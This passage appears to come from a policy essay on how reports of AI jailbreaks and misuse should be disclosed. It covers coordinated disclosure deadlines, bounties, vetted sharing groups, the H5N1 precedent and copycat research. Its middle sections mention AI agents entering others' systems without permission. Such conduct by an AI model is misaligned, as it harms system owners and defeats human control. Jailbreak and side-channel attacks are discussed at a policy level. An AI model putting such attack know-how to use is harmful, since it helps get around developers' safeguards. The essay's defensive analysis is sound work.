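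CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not anyone has a patch. The center may publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as an especially serious threat, and when necessary it negotiates the date with companies. A common date matters because the first company to publish exposes the others' customers.

Coordinated disclosure can still go wrong in many ways. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists companies with incompatible policies, flaws that become public before the company has heard of them, and unknown companies that have built the faulty component into their own products. It also lists a second report of a flaw already under embargo, which suggests that the flaw may not stay secret.

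Telling more people also makes leaks more likely. For this reason, Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations. It has also seen such sharing slow patches and lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Under OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. When a jailbreak affects several rival models, no single maintainer can make that decision.

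*Whisper Leak* (2025) is an example of coordinated disclosure to AI companies. It describes a side-channel attack, which gathers information from signals that a system gives off as it runs. The researchers told 28 AI providers about the attack in June 2025 and supplied demonstrations on request. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November.

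Five months was enough for the companies that wanted to act, and the others couldn't veto publication. But users of the companies that hadn't acted were left with a weakness that anyone could read about. The attack wasn't a jailbreak, and reading about it didn't enable anyone to extract dangerous instructions from a model. Researchers would find it much harder to publish a universal jailbreak while several companies were still vulnerable.

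### Adapting the procedure to AI

Jailbreaks also don't fit well in the CVE catalogue, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may have leaked no secrets and still be running normally. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, counted only two CVE entries for machine learning systems. They added that users of an online model often can't see which version they are using, and can't reproduce a problem once the company has changed the model.

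Their proposal replaces the universal definition with one based on each company's own description of its product. A *flaw* is any unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. The company publishes both the intent and the scope in an extended *model card*, a document that describes a model and its uses. The intent includes a mission statement and, where possible, measurable targets. The scope lists known problems that the company can't or won't fix within the next year.

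A user who finds a flaw submits a form that identifies the company, the system and the reporter. The user also describes the problem, explains how it contradicts the model card, and provides example inputs with the outputs that the model shouldn't have produced. The company first checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It may also reject a report because the examples are statistically unrepresentative.

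The statistical test exists because everyone expects AI models to make mistakes. One message that gets past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, but an easy way to get any message past the filter is worth reporting. By this reasoning, a reliable jailbreak clearly counts as a flaw. A jailbreak that works occasionally is harder to judge, although Cattell and colleagues accept that some failures are intolerable even if they happen only once.

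The obvious weakness is that the company writes the card, so it could declare that its model has no protections and that attacks on them are out of scope. Cattell and colleagues propose two safeguards. If enough people use a model for a purpose the card leaves out, the company has to add it. Someone whose report is rejected can also appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the company's confidential data. The panel can recommend making a serious problem public even if it lies outside the card.

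Once the company accepts a report, the system keeps the examples and retests them on later versions of the model, because old problems can return. This would be useful for jailbreaks but also risky, since the system would hold a collection of attacks, some of which might work again. The paper says much more about who decides whether a flaw is real than about when the public should learn of it. On timing, it cites researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, told OpenAI, and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

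The proposal was tested at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, where participants received a model card, submitted reports with statistical support and took disputes to a panel. Longpre and colleagues regard the trial as proof that outsiders can carry out structured evaluations of AI on a large scale. But the event was public and the company participated fully, so it was an easy test of a procedure meant for companies that might prefer to ignore reports.

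Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI form, described earlier, instead follows a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others and accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, whatever the company has said about its product. A jailbreak is therefore reportable even if the company has declared no protections for the model. So is the fraudster's polite business letter, which wouldn't count as a flaw under the proposal by Cattell and colleagues because the model is meant to write letters.

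Reporters must fill in six fields on the form and can fill in up to 30. The fields cover how to reproduce the problem, the evidence for it, and how severe the harm is for individuals and for society. The form also asks whether the reporter plans to go public, when, and through which channels. Companies told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to fix first, but of the 12 existing systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it. Without it, the company may not know that an embargo has begun.

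The form handles shared flaws by suggesting recipients. When a reporter names a model, the form lists the model's developer, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The reporter then chooses from dozens of recipients and sends the same report to each one selected. This is an improvement for reporters, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors.

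*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes letting recipients choose which reports they get. New disclosure centres would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags they cared about. Meta might follow reports about its Llama models, for instance, and a government agency might follow anything that affected cybersecurity. Subscriptions could get a report to companies that the finder had never heard of, but they could also send an unfixed jailbreak to many people at once. Project Zero's objections to sharing under embargo would apply fully unless the centres limited who could subscribe or what each subscriber saw.

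Neither approach gives the recipients a common deadline. FLARE-AI records the finder's plans and delivers the report, but the finder still has to negotiate with each company or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to do it.

### Bounties and permanent secrecy

Many companies run a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. About 36% had no channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that covered AI, 90% accepted reports about people extracting a copy of the model and 71% accepted reports about people planting instructions in its input, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

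OpenAI takes reports through two channels. According to Longpre and colleagues, its bounty on the Bugcrowd platform concentrates on security flaws in ChatGPT and the developer API. Reports of forbidden content go to a separate form, for which their survey recorded no route to public disclosure and no sharing with other organisations. Google also sends reports of content violations to separate channels. A programme that accepts reports of stolen passwords may therefore not accept a report of a jailbreak that produces weapons advice.

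Longpre and colleagues report that Anthropic's model safety bounty on HackerOne is open by invitation only. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks and publish it at an agreed time, while those who find weapons jailbreaks need the company's consent to publish them, even after a fix.

The cyber arrangement is close to coordinated disclosure, although a company could stall if nothing limits how long the two sides may take to agree. The weapons arrangement is not coordinated disclosure, in which the finder accepts a delay and the public eventually learns of the flaw. If the company can refuse permission forever, the finder has no deadline to enforce and the company faces none of the pressure that made deadlines useful. A company can pay for a report and still practise coordinated disclosure if the embargo ends, for example after 90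 days, but not if it is paying for permanent silence.

Some researchers refuse such terms. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out any programme that prohibits public disclosure or tries to control the security firm's work. When a company declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero treats it as an ordinary bug and publishes the details, which gives companies a reason to assess reports carefully. That rule would be dangerous for jailbreaks, because a company may reject a report on the grounds that its bounty doesn't cover forbidden content, and the jailbreak may still produce usable instructions for a weapon.

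It may be right to keep such a prompt secret for good, and coordinated disclosure doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack. CERT/CC's definition calls for disclosing that a flaw exists and how to mitigate it. A bounty could permanently forbid the finder to release the prompt, but promise that after a fixed number of days they may say which models it affected and whether the company fixed the flaw. The finder could then embarrass a negligent company without giving attackers the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar.

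### Misuse already under way

Coordinated disclosure starts with an outsider who has found a weakness and wants it fixed. When people are already misusing a model, there may be no such outsider. Often only the attacker knows at first, or the company discovers the misuse in its own records. If the company discovers it, the same people receive the information, judge its importance and decide whether to tell anyone. They can close the account, adjust a safeguard and say nothing. Outsiders then can't set a deadline for publication because they don't know about the misuse.

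Project Zero and VulnCheck both cut their disclosure deadlines to seven days for software flaws that attackers are already using, but they can do this only if a researcher has found out about the attacks. VulnCheck reasons that the attackers have an advantage and defenders need to know about it. Users can then switch off the faulty feature or watch for intrusions, even before a patch exists.

When someone jailbreaks an online model, ordinary users can't repair the safeguard, and the company that can may already know about the jailbreak. Publishing the prompt after a week could also increase the number of attackers from one to hundreds. Possible victims still need to know quickly what the fraud or attack looks like, and other AI companies need to know what to search for in their own records. A seven-day limit would make sense for those warnings, but the public doesn't need the prompt to act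 on them.

Coordinated disclosure is even harder to apply to misuse without a jailbreak. When a fraudster combines ordinary requests, the company may have no flaw to fix, and an embargo that lasts until the fix would then never end. Someone would have to choose an end date for other reasons, such as giving the company time to look for related accounts or the police time to gather evidence.

Outsiders can still report what they see. If a reporter indicates on the FLARE-AI form that harm has already occurred and that a malicious person could exploit the flaw, the form includes questions about how someone detected the attack, what the attacker wanted and what resources the attack required. It also has a field for a session identifier, so the developer can find the conversation in its records. A researcher who built a jailbreak could easily supply that identifier, but a fraud victim has usually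 seen only the finished letter and may not know that an AI model wrote it.

Governments could instead start the delay before disclosure by requiring companies to report incidents. Longpre and colleagues note that laws such as the European Union's AI Act are beginning to do this. A company would then have to report misuse even when no outsider had noticed it. But the report would go to an authority, and other companies and the public would learn from it only if the authority or the company shared the information.

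## The case for sharing reports only with vetted readers

Immediate publication and coordinated disclosure both end with the public reading about the attack. Supporters of *tiered access* would instead show the full report only to a few vetted readers and give everyone else a summary, perhaps permanently.

### Why some details might never become public

Suppose a report contains a universal jailbreak, the model's advice on making a nerve agent as proof that it works, and an explanation of how the company caught someone using it. No embargo would be long enough to make this report safe to publish, because the advice stays dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak, and the jailbreak may still work on downloaded models. The explanation also helps attackers for as long as the company relies on the same detection method.

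Secrecy is practical only if few people need the details. A handful of companies run the leading AI models, and they can prove who they are and sign an agreement. These conditions are close to those under which Swire expected secrecy to work.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. Candour is especially useful when misuse doesn't involve a jailbreak. If one company privately tells another what gave a fraudster away, the second can search its own records for the same pattern without the fraudster learning what to change.

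### Labels, membership and penalties

Security teams commonly mark restricted information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). SecurityWeek reports that a British government centre created it in 1999 and that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, launched the current version, TLP 2.0, in August 2022. The sender gives the information one of four labels, which FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines as limits on how far recipients may share it. The amber label has a stricter variant.

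| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients or customers who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | Other organisations in the same community or sector, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Senders can add further limits, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. They might need to for jailbreaks. Under plain amber, an AI company could forward a working jailbreak to every business customer with a reason to worry about it, possibly thousands of firms. Green would allow it to reach a whole industry. A sender who wants only the engineers responsible for the safeguard to see the prompt needs red or amber-strict.

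Someone also has to choose the label, and companies may disagree about how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, which grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would make it easier to put similar reports in the same tier. Both proposals come from the industry whose products they would grade, but outsiders can read the criteria.

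A label by itself can't stop anyone from forwarding a message, so it works best in a group that can punish a breach. In the United States, companies in the same industry often exchange warnings through an *Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (ISAC), such as FS-ISAC for banks and other financial firms. An ISAC can vet applicants and expel a member that leaks, which would then stop receiving the other members' warnings. A contract can also expose a member that leaks to a lawsuit, and a government can impose fines.

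### Security secrets in transport and nuclear material

Under US transport law, leaking *Sensitive Security Information* (SSI) can bring a civil penalty. SSI is unclassified information that the government restricts because its release could harm transport security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on the disclosure of SSI* (2013) applies to many kinds of "covered persons", including railways and companies that ship hazardous materials by rail. They must lock SSI in a desk, cabinet or room when they aren't holding it, and they may normally show it only to other covered persons who need to know it. If they learn that SSI has reached someone unauthorised, they must promptly tell the Transportation Security Administration or another responsible agency.

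Anyone can read a pilot's account of a misunderstood clearance in NASA's reporting programme, but a security reporting system should restrict access to reports of weaknesses that a hijacker could exploit. The two systems cover the same airports and sometimes the same employees, but are built on opposite assumptions about who will read the reports. AI developers could similarly publish accounts of honest errors and restrict accounts of attacks.

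The duty to report leaks is worth copying. If a restricted jailbreak leaks and nobody tells the other recipients, they will go on assuming that attackers don't have it. Warning them quickly lets them retest their models and search their records for the jailbreak.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) records both accidents and crimes in its *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. Since 1995, the database has recorded incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control, and it sorts them by whether the intent was malicious, not malicious or unclear. The agency publishes guidelines for each participating state's point of contact. States and selected international organisations use the database to exchange information, while the public gets a factsheet of totals and trends.

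Even the totals can be informative. The March 2026 factsheet covered 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), 730 of them were thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55% of those happened during transport. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) adds that 359 incidents, nearly 8% of the total, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. These figures show readers that transport needs better protection without revealing which sites are poorly protected. An AI equivalent might give the number of frauds that involved a jailbreak without describing any of the jailbreaks.

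But participation is voluntary, and confidentiality hasn't made reporting complete. NucNet reports that only 34 of the 145 participating states submitted incidents in 2025, though many of the others may have had none. The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributed to states reporting older events late. Outsiders can't easily tell from the annual totals whether more incidents happened in a given year or states reported more old ones.

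### What AI companies share today

The Frontier Model Forum runs the channel closest to what supporters of tiered access want. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models (including jailbreaks), threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum piloted the arrangement among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

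Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For instance, they can test their own models against a competitor's jailbreak or use it to create training examples that close a gap in their safeguards. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, because regulators might otherwise object to rivals exchanging confidential information.

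The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. This is evidence that direct competitors will share attacks on their own products. However, the update gives no numbers and doesn't identify a jailbreak that one company blocked because another had warned it. Because the full agreement isn't public, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't establish how the Forum enforces it, or whether it does.

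**MITRE's AI Incident Sharing** has a wider membership. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, launched it in 2024 alongside ATLAS, its public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Collaborators on the wider project include Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, several banks and FS-ISAC. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) explained that useful incident data covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The records use STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information between security tools.

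MITRE says anyone may submit an incident to its sharing scheme through a public website, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data. Submitting an incident also puts the submitter's organisation under consideration for membership. This encourages people to contribute, but an attacker could submit a plausible incident to apply, so the scheme's safety depends heavily on the vetting. Anonymising the records protects the victims but doesn't remove the description of a working attack. MITRE has described the scheme's design in more detail than its results, and it's unclear how many incidents members have shared.

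The US government's channel is the **Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative** (JCDC), through which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with companies and with American and foreign agencies. CISA issued its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) after two exercises in which participants rehearsed their response to AI security incidents. The playbook encourages partners to report malicious activity against AI systems, suspicious behaviour, incidents and vulnerabilities. Partners can email these reports, using Traffic Light Protocol labels.

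The legal protections resemble those in aviation. GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to the document, lists several protections that companies received under a 2015 law. Companies could share qualifying threat information without waiving legal privilege. The public couldn't obtain that information through a freedom-of-information request, and regulators couldn't use it in enforcement.

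The playbook is voluntary, and it excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment, which partners should handle through their own procedures. The JCDC channel therefore suits reports of a stolen model or a hacked chatbot, but apparently not of a jailbreak that only produces advice on making a biological weapon, even though that is one of the strongest candidates for restricted sharing. The partners practised working together in the exercises, but this isn't evidence that companies have since used the channel for real misuse.

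A fourth channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 organisations, published the plans in August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes confidential reporting of incidents and near misses that emphasises learning rather than blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members could include AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers and independent researchers, with governments as observers. The draft focuses on AI agents that enter other people's systems without permission, so many incidents would have no human attacker.

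SAFE would also publish some of what members learned, such as reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks. But *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that SAFE's backers launched the alliance without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Unless the two groups exchange reports, a warning could reach the leading developers but not the wider industry, or the reverse.

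### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists tried to set up tiered access in a hurry for research that some experts considered catastrophic in the wrong hands. H5N1 bird flu rarely passes between people, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. In late 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately submitted papers describing genetic changes that let forms of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

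The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions of the avian flu papers without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to give those details to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need. *Nature* and *Science*, the journals that had the papers, agreed in principle to the cuts if the government could arrange that access. However, Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that a WHO meeting of 22 experts, mostly flu researchers, concluded in February 2012 that such access was impractical and favoured publishing in full.

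The board then reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The government accepted the advice, and the journals published both papers.

The reversal followed changes to the papers and new evidence, so it was not simply a defeat for tiered access. The revised papers clarified the results, and most of the board no longer thought the data would enable misuse in the near term. New information suggested that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Members also worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it, and doubted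 that surveillance would benefit soon.

Both sides still wanted a way to share sensitive findings with selected readers. The board wrote that the need for one had "never been more apparent", because more dangerous papers would probably follow. Michael Osterholm, a board member who objected to the decision, complained that it "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", as quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

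### Why the government couldn't build a vetted readership

The US health department explored a restricted-access system and rejected it as infeasible for the two papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* set out the difficulties in 2013. Someone had to store the full text, but journals exist to distribute research and may have no way to divide their subscribers into tiers. *Nature*'s editors said they would no longer consider redacting papers or limiting access to selected recipients. *Science*'s editors were willing to support an international system, but none existed.

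Someone also had to decide who qualified, including researchers who might need the details years later. Those readers would write their own papers, which can easily reveal a secret method they build on. Scientists also discuss unfinished work at seminars and conferences. According to the biodefence expert Richard Ebright, many flu researchers had already seen the manuscripts, so restricting access at that stage would have achieved little.

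The international problems were worse. Under a WHO agreement, countries that supply flu viruses expect a share of the benefits from research on them. Some of these countries might have seen restricting the papers as a breach and stopped sending samples, leaving everyone less prepared for a pandemic.

US export law created another obstacle. Research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt from export controls, but loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Telling a foreign colleague in an American laboratory about the work can then count as an export and require a licence. A university that accepted such a review to protect a dangerous result might have to keep some of its own staff away from the research.

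The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might overcome these problems. The government already vets scientists who work with certain dangerous pathogens. It could have adapted that system to control access to information, but it would have had to do so while two journals were waiting to publish.

Misuse reports avoid some of these obstacles. The developers who need a jailbreak report are easier to identify than every laboratory that might study a flu strain, and they don't depend on samples that a country could withhold in protest. If a company finds misuse in its own records, outsiders will not know the details unless the attacker or a victim has shared them. Secondary publication remains a problem because a paper on a new safeguard may reveal the attack that the safeguard was built to stop. National borders also remain an obstacle because companies in many countries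 develop AI models.

The H5N1 dispute also suggests that a restricted channel has to exist before anyone needs it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that it took a year to work out the agreement's scope with members' experts and lawyers, even though the members were a small group of companies that had already chosen to work together.

### The risk of leaks

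Every additional reader could leak a report. If each of *n* organisations has an independent chance *p* of leaking in any year, the chance of at least one leak over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). Nobody knows *p* for AI companies. If it were 1%, six organisations would have about a 6% chance of a leak in one year and a 45% chance over ten. With 120 organisations, roughly the number in the alliance behind SAFE, the chance would be about 70% in the first year.

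These figures are only an illustration, and real leaks may not be independent, since one hacker might break into several members' systems. They still show a difficulty for tiered access, because the best argument for it concerns details that stay dangerous for years, and members have to protect those details the longest. A shared collection of jailbreaks is also an attractive target, which is partly why Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI without a central store.

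Supporters can reply that publication is certain to give the details to everyone, while a leak might reach only a few people and might happen after companies have blocked the jailbreak. They can also reduce the number of readers by sending each report only to the companies whose models it affects, instead of to every member. These replies are good for a new universal jailbreak but weak for one already on open forums, because attackers can find it with a search.

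### Developers and countries outside the group

Keeping the group small reduces the risk of leaks but leaves other developers unprotected. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes in its full title that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". An attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another's, so if six companies block a jailbreak and a seventh never hears of it, the attacker may lose only a few hours by having to switch to the seventh.

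The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That might eventually include xAI, which isn't among the six. Smaller developers would probably wait longer, and some couldn't afford a secure system or a team to act on the reports.

Members could give those developers a defence, such as a filter or a set of tests, without sharing the attack it counters. The Forum intends to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, and SAFE proposes a public catalogue of protective measures. This helps when the defence works without revealing much. But a detection rule can show attackers what to avoid, and a test for a jailbreak may have to include the jailbreak.

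Joining a vetted group doesn't oblige a company to act on the reports it receives. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others, so it already has much of the access that a vetted group would offer. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers that listen but dispute the severity of a finding, set their own timetable for improving safeguards and don't promise to fix anything. A confidential group hides such delays from the public unless it publishes what its members did.

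Excluding whole countries is harder to avoid. All six members of the Forum are American companies, although people elsewhere also build capable models, some of which anyone can download. A European company could sign the same contract as an American one, but the US government might object to giving a Chinese company working attacks on American models. The Chinese government might object to the reverse.

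The IAEA has persuaded 145 states, some of them rivals, to take part in its database, but they choose what to report. A record of stolen material also doesn't help its readers steal more, whereas a working jailbreak would let them repeat the attack. Rival governments could more easily exchange a warning that a type of attack exists and affects certain models, and each developer could then find the details by testing its own models.

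## Whether publicity produces copycats

Delaying a misuse report or restricting who can read it makes sense only if publishing it would lead more people to attack. A *copycat* is someone who repeats an attack, or tries to, after learning of it from a report or from publicity. Publicity could encourage copycats by showing people that an attack is possible, teaching them how to do it, or making them want the attention the first attacker got. These effects call for different precautions. For example, leaving a prompt out of a report keeps readers from learning the method, but it doesn't stop them from wanting the same attention.

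Researchers have mostly studied imitation in suicide, mass shootings and attacks on software. They can rarely control what the media publish, so they usually compare events before and after publicity. Something other than the publicity may explain any difference they find.

### Suicide

Imitation of suicides reported in the media is called the *Werther effect*, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide young men across Europe reportedly copied. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of studies that counted suicides before and after media reports, over periods of up to two months. It included 31 studies and based its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

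In 14 studies of media coverage of celebrity suicides, suicides in the general population rose by 13% after the coverage (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). In 11 studies of coverage that reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Coverage of suicide in general had no clear effect, but only five studies measured this. Most of them covered only the few days after publication, and they grouped harmful and harmless articles together.

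The 30% figure is the most relevant to misuse reports because it concerns information about a method. Some of the increase may have come from people who would otherwise have used a different method. That can't explain why total deaths also rose, so Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think knowledge of the method is only part of the cause. Readers may also identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as a normal response to difficulties. Deaths of entertainers had a larger effect (17%) than deaths of other celebrities (8%), which fits with identification. But the studies of entertainers tended to look at one very famous person, so the effect of identification is hard to separate from the effect of fame.

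These studies can't prove that the coverage caused the deaths, and their results varied widely. The pattern of published results also suggests that some studies finding no rise in total deaths were never published, in which case the 13% estimate is too high. The results for specific methods showed no such pattern.

The review left out studies of new suicide methods, which are the closest parallel to an unpublished jailbreak. Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, summarised earlier research as suggesting that reports of a new method increase its use, whereas reports of a familiar one seem to do so only if a celebrity used it. According to a later study of mainland China, a method that first received wide publicity in Hong Kong in 1998 became, within five years, the second most common there and in Taiwan. Few of these deaths replaced deaths by other methods. If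 attacks on AI follow the same pattern, publicity is much more dangerous for a new jailbreak than for one already circulating.

Some coverage seems to prevent suicides. Researchers call this the *Papageno effect*, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom others talk out of killing himself. *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,367 articles available in Toronto between 2011 and 2014, and compared the number of suicides in the city in the week before each article with the numbers in the following four weeks. Suicides rose after the 2,882 articles that described either a celebrity's suicide or someone else's suicide and its method. They fell after the 355 articles that covered ways of coping or getting help without describing suicidal behaviour, and barely changed after the rest.

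The study's weakness is that it treated the articles as independent, even though Toronto's readers saw about 30 of them a week and many harmful and protective articles therefore preceded the same deaths. The number of protective articles also more than doubled over the period, so some other change in the city could account for part of the fall. Better evidence comes from a few randomised trials in which people read stories about someone who overcame a suicidal crisis. These trials suggest that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, but they mainly measured thoughts, not deaths.

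Misuse reports have no obvious equivalent, because the protective stories help people in distress see another way out. A report on how a developer caught a fraudster might deter other fraudsters, but none of these studies tested deterrence.

Many countries have media guidelines against describing suicide methods. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared periods before and after guidelines appeared. The share of reports that left out the method rose by about a third. Only three studies counted suicides, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Guidelines can evidently lead journalists to leave out dangerous details, but it's still uncertain how many lives this saves.

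### Mass shootings

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, asked whether one mass killing makes another more likely soon afterwards. They used a *self-excitation model*, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events:

expected events on day *t* = baseline(*t*) + *N* × Σ *P*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

The baseline is the number of events that would happen anyway, and it can change over time. *N* is the average number of new events each event incites. *P* spreads that influence over the following days so that it decays exponentially. The sum adds up the remaining influence of every earlier event, where *tᵢ* is the date of event *i*.

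The researchers fitted the model to 176 mass killings with firearms in the United States between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four deaths. They estimated that each killing incited 0.30 new ones (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56) and that its influence lasted 13 days on average. For 188 school shootings, the estimate was 0.22 new shootings each.

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings in which three or fewer people died. Their estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the larger killings, but it missed significance because it was much less certain. They suggested that the smaller shootings are more common and therefore less sensational, which would point to publicity as the cause of contagion. With such similar estimates, the comparison is weak evidence about publicity, and the study didn't measure news coverage.

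Other researchers did measure coverage and reached opposite conclusions, according to The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence. The criminologist James Alan Fox points out that shootings can cluster for reasons other than publicity, such as economic conditions. In 2021, he and four co-authors counted stories about shootings in more than a dozen newspapers, on television and on the Associated Press wire. Coverage jumped after mass public shootings, especially in the first three days, but they found no sign that these jumps led to more shootings. They had few cases, so they could have missed a modest effect.

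Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, used natural disasters to study the effect of coverage, because disasters push other stories off the evening news for reasons unrelated to shootings. According to The Trace, they found that fewer shootings followed when disasters had displaced shooting coverage on ABC's main news programme, and that the effect of coverage lasted up to a month. An earlier version of the paper put it at four to ten days. This design gives a better reason to believe that coverage matters, but the results depend on a single programme and on disasters having no other connection with shootings.

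The researchers also disagree partly because they ask different questions. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on media exposure and violence, notes that some studies test whether the rate of shootings rises, while others examine whether a particular offender copied a particular predecessor. The man who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School took inspiration from the Columbine and Virginia Tech shootings, which had happened years earlier. A model of effects lasting about two weeks can't detect imitation after such a long gap. Fox's result is therefore evidence against a rapid wave of shootings after news coverage, but not against the existence of copycats.

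Jetter and Walker also examined whether coverage gives people the idea of murder, attracts those who want fame, or leads people to imitate shootings specifically. Murders in general didn't increase after coverage of shootings. The timing of shootings around predictable events that compete for attention, such as the Olympics, didn't suggest that shooters were seeking fame, but shootings were more common after the anniversaries of the deadliest past attacks. They concluded that the evidence favoured imitation of shootings. This evidence about motives is indirect, and individual shooters may still have wanted fame.

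### Attacks on software after disclosure

Attacks on software are closer to AI misuse, and computers record many of them. A *zero-day attack* exploits a flaw before the public knows about it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) summarised their earlier paper, *Before We Knew It*. They had used data from 11 million computers running products from the security company Symantec. They took publicly known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched old download records to see when those files first appeared.

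Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Fifteen of these had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased up to 100,000-fold, and between 183 and 85,000 more variants of malicious files appeared each day, depending on the flaw. Attackers may have repackaged some old files to make them look new, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this could explain such a large increase. They thought other criminals had started to reuse attacks known to work.

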